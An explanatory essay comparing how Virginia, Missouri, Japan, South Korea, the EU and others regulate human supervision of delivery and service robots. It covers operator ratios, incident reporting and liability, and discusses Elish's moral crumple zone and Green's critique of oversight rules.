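As of December 2026, a company can legally run service robots in many places without anyone watching them. None of the rules compared here appears to limit how many robots one operator may supervise or how quickly a supervisor must respond. Virginia requires little more than that the robot display its operator's identity, while Japan requires a remote person who can drive it.

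### Virginia and Missouri

Virginia lets delivery robots use pavements and crosswalks at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, a robot must obey signals, keep public rights of way clear and have brakes that bring it to "a controlled stop". It must also display a number and "a means of identifying the personal delivery device operator". This section of the Code doesn't require anyone to watch the robot, answer its calls or report its accidents.

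TechNewsWorld reported that Virginia's original law, passed in 2017, required a human operator to "actively control or monitor" the robot. The state amended the section in 2020, and the current text has no such requirement.

Virginia requires operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance for the "combined operations" of their robots, so a company with 2,000 robots faces the same minimum as one with 20. Nine bus passengers were reported injured after the Tallinn crash. Divided equally among nine people, $100,000 would come to about $11,000 each.

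Missouri law, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines the operator as "an entity or its agent" that exercises "physical control or monitoring" over the robot's navigation and operation. A customer who orders a delivery or a business that only dispatches the robot is not the operator. The definition helps identify who is answerable, but it doesn't specify how closely that party must monitor the robot. A company that gives help only on request could argue that monitoring by its software is enough.

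Neither Virginia's section nor Missouri's definition guarantees that a passer-by can reach a supervisor. West Virginia comes a little closer by requiring the operator's name and contact information on the robot, according to Counsel Stack's *West Virginia § 17C-24-2*. But the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §17C-24* bars cities from restricting the hours or zones in which the robots run, so a city couldn't ban night deliveries if it found that nobody answered the operator's phone at night.

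### Japan's remote operators

Since April 2023, small robots in Japan have been able to use pavements under much the same rules as pedestrians. They may be up to 120 cm long and 70 cm wide, and may travel no faster than 6 km/h. According to Shimane Prefectural Police's circular for officers, *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024), the remote operator must be able to make the robot go forwards, reverse, change speed and turn, as well as stop it. A robot that drives entirely by program and cannot be controlled remotely does not qualify. Automatic obstacle avoidance is acceptable as an aid to the operator.

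Article 14-3 of Japan's Road Traffic Act requires the operator to work the controls reliably and move the robot without endangering others. The circular's examples of a breach include watching unrelated pictures on a screen, drinking alcohol, and leaving a robot stationary halfway across a road.

In Japan, a company must notify the authorities at least a week before it starts. It must describe its training, what the robot does when the connection fails, and how investigators can later identify the operator, and it must state the maximum number of robots per operator. Japan itself sets no maximum, but police are supposed to check that operators can meet their duty of care at all times. It is hard to see how someone guiding one robot could do that for 19 others, unless the robots' automatic braking counts as most of that care.

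The main purpose of the notification is to let police reach an operator who isn't standing beside the robot, according to Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023). Officers accept it after checking that the form is complete, without testing whether the robot is safe. The documents on the robot's design are included so that officers know what will be on the road.

Police can then give the operator orders by phone or through the robot. The police at the SWAT operation in Arizona had no direct line to the operator. Police can also press an emergency button, which must be within easy reach from the front and the back. The circular sets no deadline for reporting incidents, but the authorities can demand reports, inspect the company's offices and examine its operating logs and shift rosters.

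These rules may change. Minutes of a discussion at METI, Japan's economy ministry, list the legal treatment of remote operation and monitoring as an open problem in its plans for delivery robots.

### South Korea's certificate

South Korea mainly regulates the machine. An outdoor robot needs a safety certificate under the Intelligent Robots Act. Ko reported that Woowa Brothers obtained a licence from the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement in July 2026 for a lighter, faster model of its grocery robot.

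Changing the operator ratio seems to need no similar approval, though moving from two or three robots per person to more than 20 could affect safety as much as a new robot body does. South Korea's Road Traffic Act requires whoever operates or manages the robot to handle its controls accurately and avoid endangering others, but it does not specify how many robots a person can handle accurately at once.

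### The EU's supervisory function

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, is unusual in explicitly addressing the supervision of autonomous mobile machines. It defines the supervisory function as remote, "non-permanent" surveillance, so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously. Under this definition, the supervisor works through a device that delivers information or alerts and lets them give limited orders.

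Where the supervisory function is relevant, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of dangers that need intervention. The supervisor may use it to stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run when the function is inactive.

That last rule is stronger than anything in Virginia's section because it prohibits a fleet from continuing to move with its supervision system switched off. But the duty falls on the manufacturer and concerns the equipment, so a robot could still comply if its alerts appeared on a working screen with nobody there to see them. The rule does not cover most robot vacuum cleaners, because EU law treats domestic appliances separately.

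### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about the human supervisor. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

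Neither article applies to any service robot yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

Under the same amendment, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Makers of machines containing AI had faced overlapping duties under two laws, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The European Commission must now add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026)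 points out.

The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect. The list includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of a delivery robot will therefore probably have to design it for effective oversight, but the company that runs it may never be bound by the AI Act's duty to staff that oversight properly. This looks like the most important gap in the European rules, since the experiments described earlier suggest that breaks, workload and training matter at least as much as the screen.

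Whether a particular robot is high-risk depends on what its AI does:

- A delivery or cleaning robot can be high-risk if its AI is a safety component and product law requires an outside body to assess it. As machinery, it will get its oversight duties from the Commission's new rules.
- A security robot that identifies people at a distance by their faces is high-risk under Annex III, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly from December 2027. Two people will normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
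- A hospital robot can be high-risk if it is a medical device, but a cart that carries linen is not one.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which would include a system that brakes for children. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency has no such function. The detector that triggers a robot's call for help is a difficult case, because a maker could describe it as a way to save supervisors' time. It should still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people, because the definition also covers such software.

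A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, such as police robots, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Standards and a comparison

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for service robots. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A second edition, which extends to professional and commercial robots, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. An earlier draft of the second edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, so a delivery robot could meet it without being tested on crossing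 roads.

| Rule | What it demands of supervision | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | An identifiable operator | In force | None in the delivery-robot section |
| South Korea | Accurate, safe handling of the controls | In force | Unclear |
| Japan | A remote person able to drive the robot | In force | On demand |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Information, alerts, and the ability to stop the robot or move it to safety | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI, under rules due by August 2028 |
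| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The maker reports serious incidents under Article 73, normally within 15 days |
| ISO 13482 | Safe design of the robot | Voluntary; second edition in final draft in June | None |

### Senator Markey's promised bill

The United States could eventually get federal rules on remote staff, but probably only for robotaxis and other road vehicles. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would "soon" introduce a bill to set standards for where remote assistants work, their qualifications and their connection latency, and to require companies to report on them. He doesn't appear to have introduced it by early December.

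Senator Edward J. Markey introduced a different bill, the AV Safety Data Act, in January. According to his office, it would make companies report the miles their vehicles travel, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Had it been in force during the San Francisco blackout, it would have produced official figures on the event, but not on how long the cars waited for an answer.

California has considered going further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill, due for a hearing in April, that would set requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and emergency procedures, backed by civil penalties. The bill, too, concerns autonomous vehicles rather than pavement robots.

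### Elish's moral crumple zone

When a robot hurts someone, the supervisor is often the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the nearest human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person may absorb the blame, she argues, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

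One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor, and early accounts blamed them heavily. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. In both cases the operators and pilots made mistakes, but designers and managers had created much of the situation they faced.

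One objection to Elish's argument is that some operators are careless and deserve blame. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. The case supports both the objection and Elish's argument, because the driver was at fault but was also the only party to face criminal charges.

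Another reply is that the person blamed is often not the one who pays. In many legal systems, an employer must compensate anyone an employee carelessly injures at work, so a supervisor seldom pays the victim. A new EU directive also makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Such rules protect supervisors from ruinous claims, but not from dismissal or prosecution.

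Removing all personal responsibility would also be a problem, because meaningful human control requires somebody to accept responsibility. That person could be the manager who sets the operator ratio. Elish's argument is mostly that responsibility should match control, and the manager has more control over a supervisor's workload than the supervisor does.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

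In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore do harm, he argued, by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who use those systems.

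Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

On Japan's notification form, a company can declare 20 robots per operator without showing that anybody can supervise 20. A city council or a court may still take the completed form as a sign that the arrangement is sound.

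Green's evidence comes largely from decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so it doesn't fully apply to service robots. A supervisor who frees a robot stuck on a kerb ramp has plainly helped, whatever research on judges and risk scores has found. Dropping oversight rules also wouldn't necessarily keep unsafe robots off the street. Virginia's current section allows robots to operate without requiring anyone to monitor them.

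The best answer to Green is probably to keep the oversight and require the operating company to show that it works. Before changing its ratio of operators to robots, the company could be required to publish results from tests with staged hazards and its waiting times at busy periods. Regulators could then set a response time for dangerous places, such as roads and railway crossings.

A required response time would work better than a cap on the number of robots per supervisor. In the earlier queueing example, one supervisor with 20 robots has a one in four chance of being busy when a request arrives. If five supervisors share 100 robots, the chance that all five are busy is only about 1 percent. A cap would treat these arrangements as equally safe because both have 20 robots per supervisor.

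### One missed alert among 20 robots

Suppose one of those 20 robots stops halfway across a road at dusk and sends an alert. The supervisor is guiding another robot round roadworks and doesn't see the alert. A minute later, a cyclist hits the stationary robot and breaks a wrist.

At 10 requests an hour, a supervisor receives about 80 in an eight-hour shift, and about 20 of them arrive while the supervisor is busy. The company could have calculated this before it assigned the robots. It also chose whether an alert from the middle of a road would sound an alarm, interrupt the current task or pass to a colleague after five seconds. An internal investigation could easily stop at the finding that the supervisor missed the alert, without examining these decisions.

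The case against the supervisor is stronger if nothing else needed attention and the supervisor was watching a film, but even then some misses are predictable. A supervisor who handles 80 alerts a shift for 200 shifts a year, and catches 99.9 percent of them, will miss 16 a year, so a company that relies on one person catching every alert has designed a system that will fail.

The law would treat the crash differently from place to place. In Virginia, the cyclist would seek compensation from the identified operator and its insurance, but the delivery-robot section sets no standard for judging the missed alert. Missouri's phrase "an entity or its agent" could arguably cover the supervisor, or an outside firm that employs the supervisor, as well as the operating company. In the EU, the cyclist might have a claim against the manufacturer if the alert system was defective, but could not yet rely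 on the AI Act's supervision duties.

Japan's circular comes closest to requiring the investigation Elish would want. The supervisor may have breached the duty of care, since the circular lists leaving a robot in the middle of a road as an example. But before ordering the company to act, police must consider whether the equipment or the staff caused the breach, and whether proper precautions by the company would have prevented it. The company also answers for everyone who acts on its behalf, whether or not it employs them, so it can't avoid such an order by hiring outside supervisors.

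A fair allocation would make the operating company answerable to the cyclist and let it recover money from the manufacturer if a defect contributed. The supervisor would face discipline for serious carelessness, such as watching the film, but not for being busy with another robot.

To tell these cases apart, investigators would need records of when the alert appeared, what else was on the screen, how many robots the supervisor was overseeing and how long the supervisor had worked without a break. If the company records only how long each supervisor takes to respond to an alert, it will have evidence against the supervisor but none about its own decisions.
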